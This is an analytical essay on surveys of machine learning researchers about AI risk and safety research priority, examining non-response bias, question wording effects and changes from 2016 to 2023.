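Grace thought that a group of scientists giving a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction deserved special notice, but added that the figure could turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities". People who want to say that something is unlikely but possible may answer 5% without distinguishing it from 1% or 0.1%. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, the question also didn't specify a cause, so a high probability doesn't necessarily reflect worry about misspecified objectives.

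As with Russell's problem, the value of research depends on both the size of the risk and how much of it the research would remove. This figure and the 47% therefore don't show that researchers wanted more safety research because they saw a real chance of catastrophe.

A researcher who thinks an extremely bad outcome is less likely can still have more reason to want safety research, if they expect the research to reduce the risk more. Suppose one researcher puts the probability of such an outcome at 20% but thinks present research would remove only 0.5% of that risk, because nobody knows yet what advanced systems will look like. The expected reduction is 0.1 percentage points. If a colleague puts the probability at 2% but thinks research could halve it, the expected reduction is 1 percentage point, which is ten times as large.

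Someone who saw no chance of catastrophe could still answer "more", since the definition covered ordinary failures of everyday systems. Someone who gave catastrophe a low probability might have done so because they expected society to do the necessary research in time.

An advocate of safety research could reply that with human extinction at stake, even a tiny reduction in risk would be worth a lot of money. That may well be right, but it also assumes that research would help and that society is doing too little of it. The organizers did not directly ask whether research would help.

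The published figures also don't show whether the respondents who gave high probabilities were the ones who wanted more research. If exactly half gave 5% or more, the two groups might not have overlapped at all, though they very likely did.

The philosopher Toby Ord brought these results to a wider audience in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He called the survey perhaps the best window into what people working on AI really believe. He reported that 70% agreed with Russell's broad argument, 48% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more, 12% thought it should prioritize it less, and half put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5% or higher. His figures on priority match the paper's text but not its table. He reported the 5% figure accurately, but "agreed" is too strong for the 70%, who had said only that the argument points at an important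 problem.

In the same passage, Ord didn't mention that 63% considered Russell's problem less valuable to work on than others, or that the median respondent gave an extremely good outcome four times the probability of an extremely bad one. He also described the respondents as leading researchers. All of them had published at a leading conference, but their median career length was six years, so many were early in their careers. Ord found the 5% particularly remarkable and asked in how many other fields a typical leading researcher would see a one in twenty chance that the field's ultimate goal would be extremely bad for humanity. The survey covered only machine learning researchers, so it can't be used to compare them with researchers in other fields.

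## Who answered, and how much non-response could matter

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers for the 2016 survey, and 352 (21%) responded. The percentages for Russell's argument and for safety research come from those respondents, and whether they also reflect the field's views depends on what the other 1,282 researchers thought.

Nobody knows what the non-respondents thought. But Grace and colleagues compared their careers with those of respondents, and later survey organizers looked into some reasons researchers might not take part.

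### 352 respondents or 406

To compare careers, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 non-respondents. But by their own count only 352 people responded, and they don't explain the other 54. They kept both respondent counts, 406 and 352, in the 2018 journal version of the paper, still without an explanation.

The extra 54 people may have opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything usable. They would make up 13% of the 406, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology reports that in 2023 about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. The 54 could also come from the survey's early round, but AI Impacts mentions only "a small number" of people from that round, which would be an odd way to describe 54.

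The counts for single questions are also close to 352. Each person received one of two versions of the first part of the questionnaire, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues report 259 responses to one and 97 to the other, or 356 in all. So about 352 people probably gave opinions, and some of the 406 "respondents" in the comparison probably gave none. Counting all 406 would make the response rate 25%, which would change little in what follows.

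### How respondents differed from non-respondents

Grace and colleagues collected the data in February 2017 from academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. They measured seniority as years since the start of a PhD.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (mean) | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Logarithm of citations (mean) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 0.0015 |
| Years in the field (mean) | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
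| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| Men | 91.9% | 84.2% | 0.001 |
| Undergraduate degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| Undergraduate degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 |
| Undergraduate degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

They conclude that the differences in citation count, seniority, gender and country of origin are "small". That is fair for country of origin, since no regional gap exceeds four points and chance could easily have produced any of the gaps.

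It is hard to defend for the other three, which are citations, seniority and gender. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ, and every p-value for these three is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With twelve tests in the full table, one might fall below 0.05 by luck. Dividing 0.05 by twelve to allow for this gives a stricter threshold of 0.004, and the p-values for the logarithm of citations, years in the field and the share of men are still below it.

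The p-values show only that these gaps are probably real, but the gaps are also sizeable. Non-respondents had 65% more citations on average. A few very famous people could produce that gap, but taking logarithms reduces the influence of extreme values. The difference of 0.5 in the natural logarithm corresponds to a ratio of e^0.5 = 1.65, so the typical non-respondent also had about 65% more citations. Non-respondents had been in the field two and a half years longer, and women were almost twice as common among them. Combined with the overall response rate, the table implies that about 13% of the women and 23% of the men answered.

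Grace and colleagues also write that they can rule out large bias from the variables they measured. This is more plausible than calling the gaps small, because a gap in who answers distorts a result only if the groups also differ in opinion. Women were about 9% of everyone contacted and 5.4% of respondents. Even if their support for more safety research differed from men's by 30 points, correcting their share would change the overall result by only about one point (0.036 × 30).

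Seniority could matter more, because it divides the field more evenly. As an invented example, suppose that senior researchers were half of those contacted but only 35% of respondents, and that they were 20 percentage points less likely than other researchers to want more safety research. The survey would have overstated support by 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, but they don't report the same test for the safety questions.

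### What the organizers did about it

Differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents are a bigger worry than differences in career, because opinions can't be checked on LinkedIn. The organizers worried that researchers with strong views might be more likely to fill out a survey. They left the content and goals out of the invitation, kept the questionnaire short, promised confidentiality and offered a reward. According to the printout from AI Impacts, they sent $250 to every tenth participant, an average of $25 each.

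The welcome page described the project only as a study of progress in artificial intelligence, and the questions on safety came near the end. Researchers with strong views on AI risk, whether dismissive or worried, therefore had no obvious way of knowing at the start that the survey would ask about it.

But hiding the topic doesn't prevent non-response from people who are too busy to take part. Being busy may be why the more senior and more cited researchers were less likely to answer, and an average payment of $25 was probably not much of an incentive for them.

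### How large the bias could be

The true share for any answer is a weighted average of the two groups:

share among everyone contacted = 0.215 × respondents' share + 0.785 × non-respondents' share

Subtracting this from the respondents' share gives the bias:

bias = non-response share × (respondents' share − non-respondents' share)

Of the researchers who answered, 47% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. If no non-respondent agreed with them, the true share was 0.215 × 47%, or about 10%. If every non-respondent agreed, it was 10% + 78.5%, or about 89%. Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, we can conclude only that the true share was between about 10% and 89%.

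An assumption about the non-respondents narrows the range considerably. If they were 20 points less favourable than respondents, so that 27% of them wanted more safety research, the bias was 0.785 × 20 = 16 points and the true share was about 31%. The same calculation works for the answers about Russell's argument.

| Result | Respondents | No assumption | Non-respondents 10 points lower | Non-respondents 20 points lower |
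|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 47% | 10% to 89% | 39% | 31% |
| Said Russell's argument points at an important problem | 70% | 15% to 94% | 62% | 54% |
| Called the problem very important or among the most important | 39% | 8% to 87% | 31% | 23% |
| Called work on it less valuable than other work | 63% | 14% to 92% | 55% | 47% |

All of this leaves out ordinary sampling error, which adds roughly 8 points either way.

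Non-response could overturn some conclusions more easily than others. The 70% would remain a majority unless non-respondents were at least 25 points less likely than respondents to say yes. A gap of 17 points would turn the 63% into a minority. Sampling error already made it uncertain whether a majority of the field wanted more safety research. Non-response adds to that uncertainty, because the true share passes 50% if only 51% of non-respondents wanted more.

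It seems very unlikely that "more" would have lost its lead over "less" if everyone contacted had responded. The lead was 36 points among respondents. To cancel it, "less" would have had to lead by about 10 points among non-respondents, a difference of 46 points between two groups who publish at the same conferences.

A gap of 20 points would require supporters of more safety research to have been nearly twice as likely as everyone else to answer the survey, even though the invitation didn't mention safety. If the true share of supporters was 31%, then about 32% of them answered and only 17% of everyone else did. That is a strong effect but not an absurd one, since the men in the sample were almost twice as likely to respond as the women, and the invitation didn't mention gender either.

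### Why a low response rate doesn't prove a large bias

The response rate alone is not enough to judge a survey's accuracy, although readers often use it that way. Non-response bias is the share of people who didn't respond multiplied by the gap between their views and those of respondents. If 20% of people respond and the gap is 5 points, the bias is 4 points. If 70% respond and the gap is 30 points, the bias is 9 points.

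Getting more responses can make a survey less accurate. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 researchers favour some policy, and that 200 of the 1,000 answer a survey, 80 of them in favour. The survey gives the correct result, 40%. The organizers then send a reminder that happens to appeal to supporters, and 100 more people answer, all in favour. The response rate rises from 20% to 30%, but the result moves from 40% to 60%.

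Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll had a 31% response rate, but many of its respondents came from the organizers' own conferences, so that rate is no reason to trust the poll more than the 2016 survey.

Non-response can leave a survey accurate on one question and badly off on another, so its effect has to be judged separately for each question. People who didn't answer the 2016 survey may have agreed with respondents about when a robot will fold laundry but had quite different views about human extinction.

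The 2016 survey's 21% response rate is ordinary for surveys of this kind. Grace, Stewart and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and a survey of life scientists with a rate of 15.7%. This is a reason not to single out the 2016 survey, but its answers could still be biased, as those of ordinary surveys can be.

Better evidence comes from a survey in 2019. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report that they wrote again to all 352 of the 2016 respondents, and 84 of them (24%) replied. Of the 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences they also wrote to, 20% replied. If a fixed fifth of the field were keen on surveys about the future of AI and everyone else ignored them, nearly all of the 2016 respondents should have answered again. The actual 24% is close to the 20% expected if everyone had the same one in five chance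 of answering any given invitation.

So whether a researcher answers seems to depend more on circumstances, such as a deadline that week, than on a lasting interest in the subject. The evidence isn't decisive, because some of the 2016 addresses had probably stopped working by 2019, which would have lowered the response rate among people who were still interested, and some people who enjoyed the first survey may have felt that one was enough.

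### The charge of self-selection

Critics of the ESPAI surveys say that people who worry about AI are more likely to take them, and that this inflates the answers about risk. AI Impacts replies at length in its FAQ, mostly with data from the 2023 survey. About 2,800 people answered that survey, 15% of those with working addresses.

AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, so the disagreement is about the size of the effect. A handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. Some researchers also decline because of their opinions. In 2024 the organizers gave people who declined a link where they could say why. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to what they thought such research would lead to. One of the two was concerned that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of "systemic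 problems".

#### How many enthusiasts there could be

AI Impacts first argues that the safety community is too small to affect the results much. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer meant for people with a particular interest in the topic. That group should include nearly everyone who works on AI safety, along with many people who don't.

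The same reasoning applies to 2016, when 8% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. In the extreme case where all of them responded because of an interest in AI risk and all wanted more safety research, removing them would lower the share who wanted more from 47% to 42% (39 out of 92). If they were also all among the 70% for Russell's argument, that figure would fall to 67%.

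Non-response could distort rare answers much more than common ones. The 5% who put Russell's problem among the most important in the field, and the 8% who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems, could all be enthusiasts who were more likely to respond. If self-selection inflated any of the 2016 figures, it probably inflated these, which were already low.

#### Prior thought and concern

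The second argument is about the respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of such machines. Their median probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of concern about it, so AI Impacts concludes that highly concerned people did not produce the 5% median.

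People who had thought more about the risk tended to be more concerned. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report a median of 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it. They point out that thinking about a risk may make people worry, or worrying may make them think about it. If people who had thought more were also more likely to respond, the survey somewhat overstated concern.

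Two tables in their paper conflict. One suggests a far stronger link, with 71% of those who had thought more, and 34% of those who had thought less, giving an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a chance above 10%. The next table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. One of the tables must be wrong, so the 71% figure is unreliable.

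The argument has two limits as a defence of the 2016 results. First, it concerns the probability of catastrophe, and the organizers did not report the same check for Russell's argument or for the priority of safety research. Second, the respondents who had thought little about the subject had still chosen to respond. Their answers can show that enthusiasts didn't drive a result, but not what researchers who ignored the email would have said, including any sceptics who recognized the organizers and deleted the invitation.

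#### Recognition and dropping out

AI Impacts has some rough evidence on recognition. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some with none. All the combinations of logos had response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too, but thinks a large effect would have been visible.

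People can also quit a survey once they see what it is about, but few did in 2023. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

More people may have quit partway through the 2016 survey. Nearly all of the 355 or so who answered part three, which mentioned human extinction, seem to have gone on to part four, but judging by the counts for part five, only about 300 people answered it. Some of the other 55 may have given answers that the organizers discarded as unusable, and others may have tired of forecasting. In the worst case, all 55 quit and none of them wanted more safety research, which would lower the share who wanted more from 47% to 40%. Those who quit were more likely bored than alarmed by the subject, since they did not leave when extinction came up.

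#### Who was missing in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person they contacted. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people from Asia.

Most of these gaps seem to have had little effect on the answers about risk. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for Europe and North America, so non-response among them made the sample's estimates of risk slightly too low.

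The pattern is similar in all three surveys that compared respondents with non-respondents. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of a researcher's output and citations) than non-respondents and were more likely to work in academia. For 2016, Grace and colleagues report that 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both, but they give no workplace figures for non-respondents. If people in industry were as reluctant to respond in 2016 as they were later, the survey under-represented the researchers closest to building commercial systems. Nobody has shown whether those researchers had different views of Russell's argument.

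#### The payment pilots

The 2023 survey's organizers came close to measuring non-response bias directly. They randomly selected two groups, each with 5% of the email addresses, and offered people in one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and those in the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers then made the same offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

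Comparing the two groups' answers would have been very informative, because the extra respondents in the paid group would not have answered without payment. Suppose 10% of the unpaid group had answered and 70% of them wanted more safety research, while 20% of the paid group had answered and 65% of them wanted more. Then 60% of those who answered only for the money must have wanted more, since the average of 70% and 60% is 65%. That would be a direct estimate of opinion among some of the non-respondents, though not among those who wouldn't answer even for $50.

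Grace, Stewart and colleagues did not publish response rates or answers separately for the paid and unpaid groups. The offer to the unpaid group would also have made the groups harder to compare, unless the organizers separated the responses that arrived before it. AI Impacts says it could still run a stronger version of the test by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ.

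## What wording experiments show about the answers

The results would depend on how the organizers worded their questions even if every researcher had responded. Survey organizers usually measure this effect with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give different wordings to random parts of a sample and compare the answers. Grace and colleagues made several such comparisons in 2016, all on forecasts.

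### The forecasts

The organizers asked half of the people in the HLMI block how many years would pass before HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They asked the other half how likely it was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years. If the second group had held the same views, its median probability for 40 years would have been about 50%, but AI Impacts reports that it was 30%.

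Grace and colleagues also ran a regression that accounted for each respondent's region, gender, seniority and citations. Their coefficient implies that asking for a date rather than a probability made HLMI seem about 29% closer, with a margin of error from about 1% to 49%.

The effect of wording varied. For truck driving, the two groups agreed exactly. The group asked for dates gave a median of 10 years for an even chance of full automation, and the group asked for probabilities gave a median of 50% for 10 years. For the job of AI researcher, the first group's median was 50 years, while the second group gave only a 10% chance by then. The 32 narrower tasks fell somewhere in between. On 15 of them, the first group's median for an even chance was exactly 10 years. The second group's median probability for 10 years was below 50% on seven of those 15 tasks, exactly 50% on five and above 50% on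 three. Only a few dozen people judged each task, so single comparisons are noisy, but wording seems to matter most for remote events that are hard to picture.

A second comparison produced a much larger gap. Instead of HLMI, some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI an even chance within 45 years and full automation an even chance within 122 years. The median probabilities at twenty years were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. The two forecasts should be close, because if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

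The questions in this second comparison differed in more than one phrase. People in the full automation group first forecast four specific jobs and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go, which may have made them think of obstacles. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in all three ESPAI surveys, which shows that the forecasts are sensitive to how the question is asked. They mention both differences and say they don't know what causes the gap.

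### One wording for each safety question

The organizers published no comparison of wordings for Russell's argument or for the priority of AI safety research. In the supplementary table of Grace and colleagues' paper, a bracketed note next to the priority question reads "included capabilities vs. minimizing potential risks definition". This could suggest that other respondents answered without the definition and that the organizers compared the two wordings.

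The note almost certainly just describes the definition that everyone saw. AI Impacts' printout of the questionnaire contains one version of the priority question, with that definition, and one version of the questions about Russell's argument. The printout is missing some of the randomization logic, and its title seems to be dated 17 May, two weeks after the first responses, so the earliest batch could have had a different wording. But even if it did, nobody has published the answers to that wording.

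Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that a factual answer, unlike an opinion, can in principle be checked against a true value, such as the pay shown on a payslip. If a split-ballot experiment had tested a second wording of the Russell question and produced 60% instead of 70%, we would know that the result was sensitive to wording, but not which figure was closer to what researchers thought.

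### The 2023 test of the definition

The only direct test of the priority question came seven years later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues gave some respondents the 2016 definition with its four examples of safety research, and gave others the same definition with a fifth example, finding and reducing biases in AI models. The two groups' answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce (t(1327) = −0.58, p = 0.564).

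This null result is informative because the survey had 1,329 respondents. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% range for the difference extends to roughly 0.14 standard deviations. About 70% of the respondents wanted more safety research that year, and near that level 0.14 standard deviations is about 5 percentage points. A large effect of the fifth example is therefore very unlikely, and so it is also very unlikely that support for "safety" depends heavily on whether people think the term covers fairness.

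The definition may still have affected the answers. The original four examples were still there, including long-term existential risks, and removing that one might have mattered more than adding another. Respondents may also have skimmed the list. Kalton and Schuman describe a check on a 1966 census in England and Wales, in which one householder in six had reported the wrong number of rooms, mostly because people used their own idea of a room and ignored the official definition. By 2023 many researchers would have had their own idea of AI safety. In 2016 the term was less familiar, so the examples may have influenced their answers more.

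Another comparison from 2023 shows that wording can affect answers about AI risk. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment. They asked another for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general case, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Naming a mechanism close to Russell's apparently made catastrophe easier to imagine.

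### Yes, no and don't know

The question about Russell's argument was whether it "points at an important problem". Some people, roughly 10% according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales*, tend to say yes to whatever a questioner proposes.

The classic test comes from Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Interviewers asked half the sample whether they agreed that "most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". They asked the other half to choose between men being better suited, women being better suited, and both being equally suited. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, report that in 1974 47% agreed with the statement, but only 33% chose the same view from the list. When the survey repeated the experiment in 1982, the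 figures were 38% and 24%. (The list also offered a comfortable middle position, so agreement bias may not account for the whole gap.)

The effect was smaller among people who had been to college. In 1982 the gap was 22 points for people who hadn't finished high school and 4 points for those with more than twelve years of schooling, although the gap for the more educated group had been 11 points in 1974. If machine learning researchers respond to wording as other educated people do, a more balanced question might have lowered the share who said yes from 70% to between 59% and 66%.

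Education may not be the best guide, however, because a researcher with a doctorate can still be new to an argument. YouGov describes agreement bias as stronger among people with little information or no firm opinion, and a third of the 2016 respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. On the other hand, the Russell question probably invited less agreement bias than an agree/disagree item, because it offered two ways to say no. The 31% who chose "moderately important" are the most likely to have said yes out of politeness, since the 39% who gave a stronger answer could have chosen a milder yes.

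Agreement bias also can't explain the answers about the value of working on the problem, because that question contained no statement to agree with. Respondents who wanted to please the organizers could have called the work valuable, but 63% said it was less valuable than other work.

Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of explicitly offering a "don't know" option. Interviewers asked whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals, and for half the sample they added "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?" This raised the share of "don't know" answers from 7% to 29% in 1974, and from 4% to 14% in 1982. But the balance among those who gave an opinion hardly changed. In 1974, 84% of them said "not harshly enough" without the option and 85% with it.

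If the same held for Russell's argument, and a fifth of respondents had chosen a "don't know" option, the result would have been about 56% yes, 24% no and 20% undecided. The ratio of yes to no would be the same, but a headline figure of 56% would be less striking than 70%.

### Russell's name and the missing reply

Respondents read an argument by Russell, a famous colleague, with no reply to it. The argument might have received less support without his name or with a short counterargument. For example, the survey could have added that engineers test systems before deploying them and correct objectives that turn out badly.

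Studies of the general public suggest that the arguments in a question sometimes affect the answers. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, varied the considerations that American respondents heard in questions on political issues. This changed the pattern of support in two of the four issue areas he examined.

The closest experiment on AI experts is more recent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were an excerpt from the comment in which Russell made his argument, warnings by Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the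 reading, but the change was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that Russell's words have no effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, so each text had about 22 readers. With answers this spread out, two groups of 22 can differ by 0.7 points on the five-point scale by chance. People who have just rated a statement may also repeat their rating a few minutes later to appear consistent. No group read Russell together with a reply, so Field did not test the change that matters most here.

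Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four texts. Field reports that texts backed by an expert tended to do better than alarming scenarios or journalism, though the differences weren't significant. Russell's standing may have helped, or his argument may be better. Someone would have to show the same passage with and without his name to find out which.

Field's results also show that how worried experts appear depends heavily on which statements a survey includes. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can worry about a danger and still find the public discussion of it exaggerated. But the experts would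 have looked worried if the survey had included only the first statement, and divided if it had included only the second.

Other recent studies vary the response format, the scenario or the respondents. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) adds to the evidence on forecasts by giving separate results for AI researchers who answered with dates and those who answered with probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the severity of harms under two scenarios, so the situation changed and not just its description. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) puts a question adapted from the 2023 ESPAI to the audience of an event at Harvard.

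### More research, at what cost?

The priority question resembles one that American survey organizers have studied for decades. Interviewers for the General Social Survey ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems, and since 1984 random parts of the sample have heard different names for the same area. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, combined 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents. Some of the results were:

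| One wording | Other wording | Gap in share saying "too little" |
|---|---|---|
| The space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 points |
| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | 1.3 points |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 points |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 points |
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | 43.7 points |

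The median gap across all 11 areas was 4 points. A change of that size would put the share of researchers who wanted more AI safety research between 43% and 51%. The much larger gaps arose when the new wording brought something else to mind. "Welfare" suggests a government programme that many Americans dislike, while "the poor" suggests people in need. So replacing "AI safety research" with "research on the safety of AI systems" would probably have made little difference, but asking only about "research on existential risks from AI" could have made a large one.

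The effects of wording were also stable. Smith found no significant change in them over twenty years in eight of the eleven areas. In Schuman and Scott's comparison, the effect stayed about the same while opinion about women in politics moved by nine points. A question that inflates support may therefore still measure a change in support fairly well if the organizers keep its wording.

*A Comparison of Two Governmental Spending Scales* (Smith 1994) partly tests how much it matters that the 2016 question left out the cost of more safety research. In 1990, the same Americans answered two sets of spending questions in one session. The first was the usual set. The second, asked much later, had five answers from "much more" to "much less", very similar to those in the AI survey, and came with a reminder that "much more" might require a tax increase.

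| Area | "Too little" on the usual questions | "More" or "much more" with the tax reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 75% | 75% |
| Health | 72% | 73% |
| Environment | 76% | 62% |
| Law enforcement | 58% | 56% |
| Social Security or retirement benefits | 52% | 49% |
| Defence | 11% | 14% |

Apart from the environment, the results are very close. But this wasn't a randomized experiment, and both versions mentioned cost, since the introduction to the usual questions says that none of the problems can be solved "easily or inexpensively". The blog post *Reword This Question* objects that the tax reminder applies only to "much more", which suggests that respondents could choose "more" at no cost. A question that made researchers take the money from other AI research might have produced a much larger drop, but we can't estimate its size from these surveys.

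Smith attributes the 14-point gap on the environment mainly to context. In the usual list, the environment came right after space exploration, which few people wanted to spend more on, while the second set followed questions about jobs and the economy. If the earlier question that mentioned human extinction had any effect in the AI survey, it probably increased support for research on risks.

### Whether the forecast effects carry over

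The gap between 45 and 122 years doesn't show that the safety answers are just as unstable. To forecast HLMI, a researcher has to estimate when something unprecedented will happen, with no upper limit and little to anchor the number. Grace, Stewart and colleagues mention an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded. Answers on a five-point scale can't vary that much. A researcher might waver between 40 and 90 years and still feel sure that work on misspecified objectives is less valuable today than other work, because both dates are far away.

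Answers can still be unstable when a question offers only five options. The gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" was 44 points on a scale with three. If many people are nearly undecided between "about the same" and "more", a small change in wording can shift the percentages a lot. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* describes earlier work in which older people were harder to sway on questions about health, probably because they had already formed opinions. Many researchers in 2016 had not formed an opinion on AI safety, so their answers may have been easier to sway.

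The 70% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of considered agreement, because the one-sided passage, the famous name and the extra yes answer all tend to raise the figure. The 47% may also be too high, but "more" led "less" by 36 points, and a typical change of wording would not remove that lead.

Researchers could use the organizers' data to test whether Russell's problem seemed less valuable to work on because AI seemed far away. The full automation questions made AI seem much further away, and the people who received them then got the same safety questions as everyone else. If distance mattered, this group should have rated the work lower, but nobody has published that comparison. If there were 150 answers to the Russell questions, as estimated earlier, about 40 would have come from this group, so only a difference of about 18 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

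## What repeat surveys found

In the 2023 survey, 70% of the researchers who answered the question repeated from 2016 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from just under half in 2016. They also rated the problem in Russell's passage as more important, harder and more valuable to work on than respondents had in 2016. Most of this change had happened by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

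### The later surveys

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | Authors at the same conferences in 2018, plus the 2016 respondents | About half of the authors at the same conferences in 2021 | Authors at six venues in 2022 |
| Responses | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% or 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Wording of the safety priority question | Original | New | Original | Original, with an extra example for half of respondents |

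NIPS had changed its name to NeurIPS by then. The four venues added in 2023 were three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Together they cover a wider range of AI specialties.

The organizers of the 2019 survey reported two response rates because they divided its 524 responses by different totals in two papers. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues used 3,030 people, including the 2016 respondents. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues used the 2,652 newly invited authors and counted replies from the 2016 respondents separately. The difference is too small to matter for the comparisons here.

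### More priority for safety research

The 2016 column below uses the restated figures that AI Impacts compares with later years. The 2016 paper has 47% or 48% for the bottom row. The 2025 journal version of Grace, Stewart and colleagues' paper gives the number of answers for the three surveys that used the original wording. Its count for 2016 is 167, slightly higher than the rough estimate of 150.

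| How much should society prioritize AI safety research? | 2016 (167 answers) | 2019 (284) | 2022 (263) | 2023 (1,329) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 24% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 30% | 33% | 34% |
| Don't know | not offered | 3% | not offered | not offered |
| More or much more | 49% | 68% | 68% or 69% | 70% |

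Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who chose "much more" rose from 14% to 33%, while the share who chose "more" barely changed. The share who chose "about the same" fell by nearly half. The share who wanted less safety research was small in 2016 and stayed about as small in 2022, so the growth in support mostly reflected a drop in the share who were content with the current level.

The 2019 figure needs separate treatment because Zhang and colleagues rewrote the question after consulting safety researchers. They described AI safety research as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what their operators intend. They dropped the requirement that the research not aim mainly at improving capabilities, and removed long-term existential risk from the examples. Both changes probably made respondents more likely to choose "more", since almost any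 engineer wants robust systems. Zhang and colleagues warn that the new definition may explain the difference from 2016.

The new wording also has two advantages. One of its examples, making sure that a system's behaviour matches its operator's true intentions, is close to Russell's problem, and none of the 2016 examples were. It also specifies priority for "the tech industry, the academic field, and governments" instead of society in general, so respondents who answered "more" could less easily leave out their own field. Excluding the eight people who chose "don't know", 70% wanted more priority.

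Two explanations fit these numbers. Either the wording made little difference and support had already risen by 2019, or the new wording inflated the 2019 result and support rose to match it by 2022. AI Impacts gave some people in 2022 extra questions that matched Zhang and colleagues' survey. If the priority question was one of them, the answers could show which explanation is right.

### The answers about Russell's argument

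AI Impacts used the same passage and questions in 2022 and 2023. The main texts of the two papers on the 2019 survey report no answers about the argument, so the comparison jumps from 2016 to 2022.

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | 32% |
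| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Top two answers together | 39% | 58% | 54% |

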